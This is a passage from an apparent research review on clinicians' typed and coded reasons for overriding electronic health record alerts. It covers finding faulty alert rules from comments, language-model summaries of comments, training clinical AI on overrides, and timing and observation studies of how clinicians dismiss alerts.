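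Other comments were about timing. One doctor asked in capital letters for the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Another wrote "Never met him yet." These comments make it harder to interpret the coded reasons from the same alert. Samal and colleagues take answers such as "will discuss with patient" and "will review chart" as a sign that doctors had read and understood the recommendation. But a doctor who has just opened a chart is about to do both anyway, so these answers would be true of almost any visit, even one where the doctor ignored the alert.

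The specific comments are better evidence that the clinician read the alert. A doctor is unlikely to type "angioedema to ACE!" without noticing what kind of drug the alert was about.

### Brief or careless

A doctor who leaves out such detail may still have read the alert. Two of the shortest comments on the blood pressure alert were "aki" and "x". "Aki" stands for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function and a good reason to delay some blood pressure drugs. The doctor who typed "x" was probably just closing the window. A four-character minimum would block both comments, and that doctor could get around it by typing "xxxx".

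Most of the typed entries that Alsaidan and colleagues found in Riyadh were nonsense, which is easy to recognise, but real words are harder to interpret. VA prescribers who typed "aware" may have weighed the interaction carefully and seen no need to explain, or they may have typed the quickest acceptable word.

A made-up example shows how little a reader can learn from a short comment. Suppose 70% of doctors think about an alert before overriding it, and half of them type only a diagnosis. Of the 30% who don't think about it, 80% type only a diagnosis. Out of every 100 doctors, 35 who thought about the alert and 24 who didn't would then type only a diagnosis. If a comment says only "anxiety", the chance that the doctor thought about the alert is 35 out of 59, or 59%. That is lower than 70%, but not by enough to judge an individual doctor.

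Doctors also write briefly when they expect the reader to know the background. A colleague who sees "anxiety" in a visit report, above a note describing two failed treatments, may need no further explanation, but a pharmacist checking hundreds of orders may not have time to open the report.

Long comments can be careless too. "Benefits outweigh the risks, patient understands the risks" is twice the average length, but a doctor could type it for any patient and any drug. A minimum length would probably produce more comments like this.

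Reading many comments by the same doctor would be more informative than measuring the length of one. If a doctor types "anxiety" on every sedative order, a reader learns little from the word about any particular patient. Brown and colleagues suggest that consistently strong or weak justifications could be used to measure individual clinicians' performance. That might work for a while, but doctors who knew about the scoring would soon learn which phrases scored well.

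### Patient details and passwords

More specific comments are more likely to identify somebody. Brown and colleagues published examples with several placeholders where such details must have been. One doctor justified a PSA test by giving the age at which the patient's father had died of prostate cancer, printed as "XX". Another was "covering for Dr. X", and a third planned to see the patient again on "DATE". The first comment contains medical information about a relative who may never have been a patient at the clinic.

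Wright and colleagues found patient information and passwords in typed reasons but do not explain how the passwords got there. An alert may have appeared while a clinician was typing a password to sign an order, or the clinician may have mistaken the comment box for a login screen. Anyone who can read the log could use the password to sign orders in that clinician's name.

Patient details in free-text comments do no harm while only the people treating the patient can read them. The risk grows when a hospital sends the comments to researchers or software companies. Several hospitals in the study by Wright and colleagues would share only anonymous totals. A doctor who types a patient's name in the comment field of HL7's feedback message may also be sending that name to an outside company.

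Removing names and dates protects patients but makes comments harder to check. A reader could use "INR on Thursday at Dr. Lee's clinic" to look for the test, but not after it has been changed to "INR on DATE at Dr. X's clinic." An auditor inside the hospital could work with the original text, but an outside researcher would have to rely on the hospital's account of whether the test took place. As a compromise, the hospital could check the comments itself and release only the categories and the results.

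Brown and colleagues leave open whether hospitals can safely share these comments with patients. One doctor in their study justified a PSA test with the words "Pt insistence". A colleague would understand at once why an elderly man had the test, but the patient might well take offence. A doctor who expected him to read the comment would probably have written something more tactful but less informative, such as "discussed".

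## Searching override comments for faulty alerts

Typed override reasons have been more useful for finding faulty alerts than for any other purpose. Even a comment that is too short to help a pharmacist and too rude to show a patient can reveal that an alert is wrong. For example, the comment "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" names a drug the hospital can look up, while the code "Inaccurate warning" gives no such detail.

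### From complaints to broken rules

That comment comes from Partners HealthCare, where a student researcher reading through overrides noticed by chance that some of them sounded angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports the systematic search that followed. The researchers studied rule-based alerts, which appear when a patient's record meets conditions set by the hospital. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert. The researchers kept the 120 rules with at least ten typed comments, which had 36,369 comments in total.

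One reviewer read a random sample of 50 comments for each rule, or all of them if there were fewer. If a comment suggested a problem, the reviewer could compare it with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to that logic. It counted as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for an important fact in the chart. A second reviewer checked the classifications, and the two discussed any disagreements. They classed 62 rules as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as neither.

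Three of the rules show what the comments could reveal:

| What the alert said | What a clinician typed | What was wrong | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient on digoxin, a heart drug, has low potassium or no recent test | "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" | The alert fired if the potassium field held a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number | Alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week |
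| A patient with heart disease is not taking a beta blocker | "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" | The rule left out the drug class that includes carvedilol | Unknown, because the team changed several things |
| A patient on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, needs a blood test | "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | The rule ignored how the patient took the drug, and eye drops do not require the test | No significant drop |

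The reviewers classed the digoxin and beta blocker rules as broken and the cyclosporine rule as improvable. All three comments state a fact that someone can check in the record. Another clinician responded to the faulty beta blocker alert with "you are stupid", which gives no clue to the fault.

### Ranking rules by their comments

A hospital with hundreds of rules has to decide which to check first. Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules. They counted a rule as faulty if it was broken or could be improved.

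The simplest method ranked rules by the share of their alerts that received a comment. Another ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words or punctuation that suggested frustration. To build the list of these signs, the researchers started with likely words, read the comments that contained them, and added other signs of frustration they found there. They removed entries that matched too many ordinary comments.

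The most elaborate ranking used a naive Bayes classifier, a program that estimates from a comment's words whether it is worth investigating. A reviewer trained it by marking ten comments for each rule as worth investigating or not, without looking at the charts. The program then compared how often single words and pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the two groups.

As an invented example, suppose one comment in four is worth investigating, so the odds are 1 to 3. If "already" is four times as common in those comments as in the rest, a comment containing it has odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of being worth investigating. If the comment also contains "misfiring", which is ten times as common in comments worth investigating, the odds rise to 40 to 3, or 93%. The method is called naive because it multiplies these figures as if words occurred independently, although words such as "beta"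 and "blocker" usually appear together. Each rule's score was the share of its comments that the classifier flagged.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 10 | In the top 20 | In the top 30 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

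The area under the curve is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the classifier scored about 0.74.

Of the 20 rules the classifier picked, 17 were faulty, a precision of 85%, but a team picking 20 rules at random would find 12 or 13 faulty ones. The word list found 16 and took much less work to prepare. The number of comments did not help identify faulty rules, perhaps because clinicians write many routine explanations when a sound alert has many legitimate exceptions.

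These scores may overstate how well both successful rankings worked. The reviewers investigated a rule only when its comments suggested a fault, so a broken rule with unremarkable comments would have counted as sound. The researchers acknowledge that the rankings predicted which rules someone was likely to investigate, and predicted malfunctions only indirectly. The same person also marked the training comments and later reviewed the rules.

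Partners dropped the classifier because the comments were short and few enough for a person to read. They averaged 25 characters, and the 36,369 in the study amount to about 55 a day. The hospital began sending the team that maintains the alerts a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours, highlighting those expressing irritation.

### Why 26% is a minimum

The 75 faulty rules were 62.5% of those the researchers examined and 26.6% of all 282 active rules. The true share of active rules that were faulty is probably higher, because they did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. If only one in ten of those were faulty, the share would rise to about 32%.

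Comments also cannot show when an alert failed to appear. If the digoxin rule had missed patients with dangerously low potassium, their clinicians would have had no alert to comment on.

At least 26.6% of the rules had a fault, but the share of alerts that were wrong could be lower. A single misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, so a rule that was right 49 times out of 50 could count the same as the digoxin rule, whose repair halved the number of alerts. Without the 13 improvable rules, which did what their designers had written, the minimum share of faulty rules is 22%.

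### Reading the comments every day

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes daily monitoring at two health systems, Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians there typed 623,270 override comments, on about 1.3% of 47 million alert firings. The programme excluded drug interaction warnings and other medication alerts. The paper gives the period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41.

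Each night, a program collected the previous day's comments, marked those that expressed irritation and emailed them to the team, who often had to open patients' charts to understand them. In Boston, there were roughly 315 comments a day if the period was 41 months, or 430 if it was 30. Either way, the reading load was several times that of the earlier study.

In one case study, an alert warned anaesthesiologists that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the past 24 hours. A clinician overrode it and typed that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The chart showed two doses of carvedilol in that time, but the alert's list of beta blockers did not include the drug. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often, which suggests that nearly all the earlier warnings had been false.

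That comment was polite, so a search for angry words alone might have missed it. Frustrated comments are also rare. *'Cranky Index' Reveals EHR Alert Frustration Peaks Midweek, Highest Among Admin Staff* (Pennic, 2025) reports that the software company Phrase Health analysed 5.5 million alert comments from more than 65 hospitals and classed 0.49% as frustrated. The rate was 3.70% among laboratory staff and 0.19% among paediatricians. Ranking alerts by frustration could therefore put a sound alert shown to laboratory staff above a faulty one shown to paediatricians.

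Alerts at both health systems also showed smiling, neutral and frowning faces that opened a separate feedback form. Clinicians left far fewer comments this way (2,639), but the team received them immediately, while override comments arrived in an email the next morning. When an alert about one class of antidepressants began firing by mistake for every adult patient, feedback from the form helped the team fix it within four hours.

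The themes in typed justifications suggest that most override comments are not complaints. Rubins and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 override comments and 100 feedback-form comments. They judged that 19% described an alert firing inappropriately, 14% an alert shown to the wrong person and 22% an ordinary clinical reason for the override. About 5% expressed appreciation. Half of the sample came from a form that asked specifically for feedback, so these percentages do not describe override comments alone.

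### Evidence about the alert and about the clinician

The comment "Already received beta blocker" was good evidence about the alert because the team could find both doses in the record. But it showed little about the clinician's judgement. They may have considered the patient's heart rate and the timing of the last dose, or may have dismissed the alert on sight and typed the first objection that came to mind.

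Finding a faulty alert also requires less evidence than judging a clinician. A maintenance team needs only one true comment to find a fault, and checking a false one takes a few minutes. To judge a clinician, a hospital would need a fair sample of that person's decisions, and the few overrides with a comment are unlikely to provide one.

Even a comment that is wrong about the patient can help the team. When one of the two health systems introduced eight alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clinicians kept writing that their patients did not have it. Rubins and colleagues do not report how often the clinicians were right. The team decided that the main problem was that the wording did not explain why the alert had appeared, so they added each patient's risk factors, vital signs and test results to the alert. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed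 to find them better, though the evidence was only anecdotal.

### Summaries by language models

Clinicians at Vanderbilt typed 85,886 override comments in the year to September 2023. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 could summarise such comments for the people who maintain the alerts. They chose eight alerts, on subjects such as flu vaccination and pain scores, that had many comments or that clinicians often overrode. They removed empty comments, single characters, "na", "n/a", "ok" and anything that looked like a password. For any alert with more than 500 comments remaining, they sampled 500 at random, leaving 3,919 comments in total.

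This filtering makes sense for finding faults, since a comment like "ok" contains no clue to one. But it would distort a study of how clinicians make decisions, which would need to measure the proportion of empty and perfunctory replies.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the comments and told it to group the reasons and quote three to five examples of each. Two physicians with experience in decision support wrote their own summaries, knowing the researchers would compare them with the model's. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

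| Measure | GPT-4 | Physicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and logical | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.176 |
| Misses no important topic | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.001 |
| Adds nothing absent from the comments | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.499 |
| Useful for improving the alert | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.011 |

GPT-4's summaries were significantly more complete at the researchers' threshold of 0.01, but not significantly more useful, although the abstract describes them as both. The difference in usefulness was only a tenth of a point.

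Completeness matters most when summarizing comments to find faulty alerts, because a single comment about carvedilol can expose a broken rule, and a summary of the common reasons may leave it out. GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians on completeness, but its score was still close to neutral.

Some of the summaries pointed to possible repairs. One alert called for a clotting test called PTT when a clinician changed a heparin infusion. According to GPT-4's summary, clinicians were often monitoring the drug with other tests, such as anti-Xa levels. If the hospital accepts those tests, the rule could take them into account. Experts liked the summaries, but Liu and colleagues did not check the charts or repair any alerts, so their study does not show whether the summaries lead to better alerts.

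Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, used GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4, to sort comments from a Stanford Hospital alert about patients who might be deteriorating. The alert asked doctors and nurses to meet, then record why the patient was getting worse and what they would do, so the comments were not strictly override reasons. Of 778 typed entries, the researchers discarded 153 as uninformative and some others that fitted neither question.

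GPT-5 and a human coder assigned the same category to 82% of 357 comments about causes (kappa 0.76) and 83% of 203 comments about actions (kappa 0.78). In an early test on 40 comments about actions, kappa rose from 0.42 with a bare request to 0.73 when the researchers told the model to act as an expert coder and described the hospital setting. The model did much worse when they uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them in as text.

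The final agreement may be slightly too high. Before the full run, the researchers discussed disagreements with the model on a fifth of the comments, and both the model and the human coder refined their reasoning. The full run seems to have included those same comments. A comment can also be false even when the model and the coder agree on its category. To find a faulty alert, someone still has to compare the comment with the chart and the rule, as the reviewers at Partners did.

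Hospitals can use comments in the same way to repair AI tools. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 107 pieces of feedback on an AI agent in a health record. Some clinicians reported that it mixed up who had said what. The developers rewrote its instructions to separate patient, clinician and family, and switched to speech recognition that was better at telling speakers apart. Error reports fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December, though the monthly percentages are rough because there were so few entries.

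### Screening without comments

Hospitals can also look for faulty alerts by counting overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted clinicians at Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy alerts. The team ranked alerts by how often clinicians overrode them and looked for sudden changes, where the frequency at least doubled or halved. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

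A panel of more than 30 specialists then discussed why. The alert with the most overrides prompted physicians to review a patient's home medications. It appeared 303,166 times, and physicians overrode it 99% of the time, often because they had opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. The panel attributed four of the eight most consistently overridden alerts to regulatory requirements, so the hospital may have to keep those no matter how often staff dismiss them.

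When the panel did not recognise an alert, the team interviewed the people who built and used it. One such alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection, became much more frequent in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The interviews revealed several factors, including that the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at that time. Under Aaron and colleagues' definition, this alert would not count as broken, so the two studies' malfunction figures are not comparable.

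Searching comments can find a rule that has misfired at a steady rate since its first day. Counting alerts is still useful because it can find those that nobody comments on. It is hard to identify faulty alerts from override rates alone. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that fired 1,866 times in five days and that clinicians dismissed 91% of the time. Clinicians at the ten American organisations overrode ordinary drug interaction alerts just as often. But the clinicians who received the faulty alert also reported frustration and suspected a malfunction, and the hospital removed it within ten days.

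### Training clinical AI on overrides

Developers could use overrides to train the software that makes the recommendations, rather than to repair one alert at a time. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI that advises on chronic diseases. The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers train a model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. In this view, a doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has made the same kind of choice. Singh and colleagues work at a company called Altitude and have not yet published tests of the method.

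They divide overrides into five types, according to whether the doctor:

- knows something about the patient that the system does not;
- has the same facts and disagrees;
- lacks the time or staff;
- has to follow a local protocol;
- lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

The system should directly change its estimate of the treatment only when a clinician looking at the same facts disagrees with it. If the clinician lacks confidence, the system should instead offer support, such as instructions for adjusting the dose.

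Confusing these types could make the AI worse. Suppose the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure, and 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override it because they are unsure how to start the drug. A system that simply counted responses would conclude that the drug was a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they give each response a weight based on the clinician's estimated skill, κ, which runs from 0 to 1:

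weight = β₀ + β₁κ

With invented values, let κ be 0.2 for the 35 who override and 0.9 for the 15 who accept. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the overrides have a total weight of 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the system keeps recommending the drug. If β₀ is 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and the system wrongly stops recommending it. The example suggests that protection against this bias depends on how developers set the weights, although Singh and colleagues say that their framework is robust to it by construction.

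Recorded reasons would help to sort overrides into the five types. Singh and colleagues call them "a direct if noisy label" and would use them to start the sorting program before it has much other data. Random clicks would mostly add noise, which more data can partly overcome. Errors that lean in one direction are harder to fix, because more data with the same bias would not correct them. If half of the doctors who feel unsure click "patient preference" because it is less embarrassing than "not comfortable initiating", the system will look for missing facts about their patients and offer those doctors no help.

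Existing override reasons would have both problems. A model trained to treat the Boston promises to monitor as true could learn that a combination is safe because doctors monitor it, although reviewers often found no sign that they had. In the allergy alerts that Masud and colleagues studied, clinicians promised precautions so routinely that a model would learn little from the label about which alerts were false.

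The proposal also has no type for reflexive overrides. It estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well the model predicts their choices. If nearly everyone dismisses a recommendation, the model will learn to predict dismissal, and a doctor who dismisses it without reading will be rated as skilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would reject a model if the actions it rated highest were associated with worse patient outcomes. That check requires careful causal analysis, since doctors may treat sicker patients differently. It also cannot easily detect that the system has stopped showing a good recommendation, because clinicians can no longer accept or override it.

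Some developers learn from what clinicians change instead of the reasons they give. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses clinicians' edits to AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Its rules separate edits that add a specific fact, such as a dose, from those that make a diagnosis less certain. An edit contains the wording the clinician preferred, so developers do not need a stated reason to know what the clinician wanted.

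Singh and colleagues argue that systems that record overrides as unstructured text discard their most valuable training signal. They want structured records of what the doctor did instead, but dropping the text would remove the best evidence that a rule is faulty. In the carvedilol cases, a structured record would have shown doctors repeatedly rejecting beta blockers for patients with heart disease. A model trained on those rejections could conclude that these patients should not take beta blockers, even though they were already taking one.

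## Observation and timing of clinicians as they dismiss alerts

Logs, charts and typed comments remain after an override, but to find out whether clinicians thought before dismissing an alert, researchers have to watch them at work, ask them to explain their decisions, or time them. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) noted a lack of studies on the thinking involved. Researchers have since filled part of that gap, but their findings are mixed.

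### Overriding as a habit

Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, argue that clinicians who face too many alerts are unlikely to read them before overriding them. They propose that overriding becomes a habit over time, triggered by cues in the surroundings and repeated automatically, with limited conscious intention. Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign that clinicians find an alert irrelevant, which assumes that they read it first.

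The psychology review *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* describes a habit as a link in memory between a situation and a response, formed when someone repeats a rewarding action in a stable setting. Noticing the situation is then enough to bring the response to mind, whatever the person intends. Overriding alerts fits this description well, because the window usually looks the same and clicking the override button is rewarded immediately when the order goes through.

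Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said they clicked through alerts automatically. A mistake or a change of role could break the pattern, but it tended to return.

The habit argument draws on earlier fieldwork reported in *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues, 2011). An investigator shadowed 14 specialty teams with 46 doctors, and the researchers interviewed 16 prescribers. About half of the medication orders triggered at least one alert. Doctors overrode most of the alerts and rarely read them.

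A junior doctor who enters a consultant's order may also skip the warning deliberately, rather than out of habit, because the decision belongs to someone else. According to a news report on the study, HealthExec's *JAMIA*, senior doctors made the decisions while junior doctors sat at the computer and received the alerts. One of the doctors in Newton and colleagues' study said, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it".

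In *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support*, Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues (2013) followed 12 junior doctors for 65 hours in the evenings at a teaching hospital in Sydney. The doctors read 78% of 113 alerts but changed an order after only six. They must have read and overridden at least 82 alerts, so a high override rate does not by itself mean that doctors aren't reading the alerts.

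These doctors spent most of their prescribing time copying other doctors' orders into the system, and they read a similar proportion of alerts when copying as when making their own decisions. That weakens the idea that junior doctors ignore alerts simply because the decision isn't theirs. The pace of a ward round, with a team waiting, may matter more. The habit account can fit both results, because different settings have different cues, so neither result is a strong test of it.

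Observers can see a doctor pause over an alert but not what the doctor is thinking. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, a study of 119 alerts at an English hospital, acknowledges that an observer's presence may also change how doctors behave. If doctors read more when someone is watching, the 78% in Sydney is too high. The ward-round result would be harder to attribute to this effect, since those doctors skipped alerts with a researcher beside them.

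### A reason picked in the same run of clicks

In the warfarin example, the list of reasons opens only after the doctor has chosen to override, so picking a reason cannot have caused the override. At best, the choice records a thought the doctor had a moment earlier. If the override was automatic, the doctor had no such thought but still has to pick a reason before the order can go through.

With repetition, selecting a reason can become part of the habit of dismissing alerts. The doctor clicks "override", "will monitor" and "OK" in a single movement, and the coded reason in the log reflects no more thought than the override itself.

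Even a reason that a clinician chose consciously may not explain the override. One junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that nobody had taught them how to respond to alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense". Reasons chosen that way will look plausible to an auditor, because the doctor picked them to make sense.

The list may also interrupt the habit. Another doctor in the same study said having to explain an override forced them to skim the alert and added a little accountability. Skimming at that point could still lead a doctor to cancel the order. The selective use of "Inaccurate warning" in intensive care suggests that some clinicians choose reasons carefully.

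### What clinicians say when researchers ask

Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, tested 18 residents at a Rotterdam hospital, 12 from internal medicine and six from surgery. The residents entered orders for six invented patients, which could set off 13 alerts. They thought the study was about the software's ease of use. The researchers added noise, paging and time pressure, and interviewed each resident right afterwards about how they had handled the alerts.

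Residents overrode 154 of the 204 alerts that appeared. The researchers judged 211 responses, including some where a resident had foreseen an alert and avoided it, and found 63 (30%) incorrect. According to the fuller account in van der Sijs's thesis, the action was wrong in 51 cases and the reason in 34. These add up to 85, which is 22 more than the 63 incorrect responses, so both must have been wrong in 22 cases. In the other 12 cases with a wrong reason, the resident took the right action.

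The interviews also revealed differences that a coded reason would have hidden. One alert warned that starting captopril, a blood pressure drug, in a patient already taking a diuretic could sharply lower the patient's blood pressure. The correct response was to lower the dose, but 15 of the 18 residents handled it incorrectly. Five of their explanations said that someone would be monitoring the patient's blood pressure anyway. Three others relied on monitoring urine output, kidney function and potassium, which would not have detected a fall in blood pressure. A clinician choosing from a typical list of override reasons would have recorded any of these eight explanations as "will monitor".

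Another alert, similar to the warfarin example, warned about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with acenocoumarol, a drug related to warfarin. The researchers judged 17 responses, and all were correct actions, but one resident planned to monitor with the wrong clotting test. A pharmacist who saw only "will monitor" could not have known about the mistake. Van der Sijs and colleagues question whether that reason is safe to offer.

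The researchers also classified how much thought each response involved. Automatic responses were those that a resident could not explain or had not noticed making. Others followed a simple rule, such as "this is a standard combination, so continue". The rest involved deliberate reasoning, such as looking something up or planning to ask a specialist. Only about 5% of responses were automatic, but 80% of those were wrong. Three residents admitted they had not noticed a bleeding warning, the second alert to appear in the same window. The researchers suspect that residents may have mistaken it for the first alert and thought their click had not worked.

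The 5% does not refute the habit account, because the researchers assumed that any resident who gave a clear reason in the interview had followed a rule. Van der Sijs acknowledges that some of these residents may have acted automatically and constructed the reason afterwards. The opposite error is also possible, since people can forget a reason they had. An interview after the event therefore has some of the same weakness as an override reason, although the researcher can ask what the doctor meant to monitor.

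Clinicians who think aloud while prescribing give their reasons without delay. *Clinical reasoning in the context of active decision support during medication prescribing* (Horsky, Aarts and Verheul, 2017) describes 32 clinicians who voiced their thoughts while entering six orders each, across five record systems in two countries. They tried to reduce the risk after 40% of high-severity alerts, mostly by monitoring the patient or adjusting the dose. They left the prescription unchanged after 71% of low-severity alerts because they were confident that the patient would tolerate the drugs and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

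Horsky and colleagues conclude that "sometimes brief but often complex reasoning" came before a decision to decline an alert's advice. This is the best evidence against the idea that clinicians override without thinking. The clinicians' reasons also resemble the most common items in hospital lists, such as "will monitor" and "benefit outweighs risk". A thoughtful prescriber might evidently use those phrases, so a stock phrase in the log is not a sign of carelessness.

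But asking people to think aloud prompts them to think. Habits develop through repetition in a familiar setting, and a clinician who sees a few alerts about invented patients while a researcher listens lacks the usual workload and cues. The study shows that clinicians can reason about interaction alerts, but it did not measure how often they do so at the end of a long shift.

*Prescribers' interactions with medication alerts at the point of prescribing* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2012) is based on observations of real patients' visits. Researchers spent 102 hours observing and interviewing 30 prescribers at a VA medical centre, and saw 320 alerts. Russ's presentation of the results, *9 Factors that Influence Prescribers' Response to Alerts at the Point-of-Care*, includes examples of what prescribers said at the time.

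One doctor ordered mycophenolate, which suppresses the immune system, and overrode a warning that the patient already took a similar drug, azathioprine. The doctor agreed that the patient should stop azathioprine but could not cancel the order because it came from another VA centre. Other prescribers dismissed alerts about combinations they used routinely. One pointed out that every HIV patient takes at least three antiretroviral drugs, so a warning about duplicates was bound to appear. This judgement about the alert is sound and requires almost no thought about the individual patient.

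Russ reports that 21 of the 30 prescribers showed confusion about why alerts had appeared. If a confused doctor overrides an alert and picks "benefit outweighs risk", the doctor has spent time on it without understanding which risk the alert was about.

These studies do not compare what a clinician said about an override with the reason the same clinician recorded for it. Abraham and colleagues made a similar comparison for voided orders, but nobody seems to have made one for alerts. Researchers could easily do this in a simulation by asking participants to choose a coded reason and then explain it.

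### How long alerts stay open

Timing has the advantage that the clinician need not know about it. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured dwell times at Duke University Health System in North Carolina over 17 months. They covered 1,226,644 alerts seen by 3,796 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They sorted the 75 most common alerts into four categories:

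- prompts to fill in missing workflow data;
- billing and documentation requirements;
- reminders of a forgotten action that mattered for the patient's care;
- patient safety alerts that required a clinician's review.

The researchers left out drug interaction and duplicate alerts because the system could not time them accurately. The results therefore do not directly apply to the warfarin alert.

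| | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all alerts | 2.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Median if one click closed the alert | 2.2 to 2.3 seconds | 3.5 to 3.6 seconds |
| Median if the clinician had to type a reply or choose one from a menu | 7.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67.4% | 38.8% |

Elias and colleagues excluded responses that took more than ten minutes because the clinician had probably gone to do something else. The cutoff would hardly change the medians, but it left in shorter absences. Their monthly totals imply average dwell times of about 4.0 seconds for inpatient alerts and 7.1 seconds for outpatient alerts. These averages are much higher than the medians because some alerts stayed open for a long time, during which the clinician could just as easily have been answering the telephone as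 reading carefully.

Alerts that required a reply stayed open several seconds longer. Clinicians could have spent all of that extra time finding a reason on the menu and clicking it, so the delay doesn't show that having to give a reason made them think about the warning.

The median time was 5.2 seconds for patient safety alerts and 2.6 seconds for the other categories. Clinicians may have taken patient safety alerts more seriously, but these alerts were also more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order. They were also less familiar, since the category included 59 of the 75 alerts but only 4.3% of the total shown.

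Clinicians saw one of the alerts in the Duke data for the first time during the study. It appeared when a patient had uncontrolled blood pressure, and the clinician had to choose a planned response from a list or type one. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Clinicians may have learned where to find the right answer or settled on a usual one, and dwell times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

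Dwell times vary between hospitals. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 100,000 alerts at a US children's hospital, where the median dwell time was 8 seconds. The median was 7 seconds for alerts that appeared often and 11 seconds for those that appeared only once.

### Is there time to read the alert?

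Judging whether a dwell time is too short requires knowing how much there was to read. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of an alert about urinary catheters at a hospital campus in Singapore. Its guideline text is one 18-word sentence about how many infections are related to catheters.

One doctor told Newton and colleagues that an alert of about ten words takes three seconds to process. That is one person's estimate, but it works out at a believable 200 words a minute. At that pace, the catheter sentence takes 5.4 seconds:

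18 words ÷ (10 words / 3 seconds) = 5.4 seconds

The Duke inpatient median of 2.4 seconds is less than half that. The comparison is rough because the Duke alerts had different wording and some may have been shorter. The table below shows how many words a clinician could read in various dwell times, including at a faster 300 words a minute.

| Time open | Where the figure comes from | Words at 200 a minute | Words at 300 a minute |
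|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14.5% of dismissals in Singapore were faster than this | 3 | 5 |
| 2.4 seconds | Duke inpatient median; Singapore average at the 60th alert | 8 | 12 |
| 3.6 seconds | Duke outpatient median | 12 | 18 |
| 5.9 seconds | Singapore average at the first alert | 20 | 30 |

Physicians in Singapore had just about enough time to read the sentence when they first saw it, but not by the 60th time. Those who dismissed it in under a second cannot have read the whole sentence on that occasion, because they would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute, even ignoring the time it takes to move a mouse.

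Timing is a good way to tell when a clinician dismissed an alert too quickly to have read it, but it can never establish that the clinician thought about the warning. When an alert stays open for 20 seconds, the doctor may have given it full attention or none.

### Recognising an alert at a glance

Many of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed recognised alerts by their title, a keyword, the colours or the layout, and felt they dealt with them effectively. The researchers accept that a quick dismissal can reflect efficient pattern recognition, and that a slow response may mean the doctor is struggling with a confusing alert.

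The strength of this defence depends on the alert. The catheter message is the same every time. Interaction alerts also look alike, but the drugs change, so the prescriber has to read at least the two names, which takes about 0.6 seconds at 200 words a minute. A doctor who has just ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and knows that the patient takes warfarin could recognise the warning from the names and remember what to do. The same doctor might still miss that this patient's last INR was already 3.4, which experience with the alert would not reveal.

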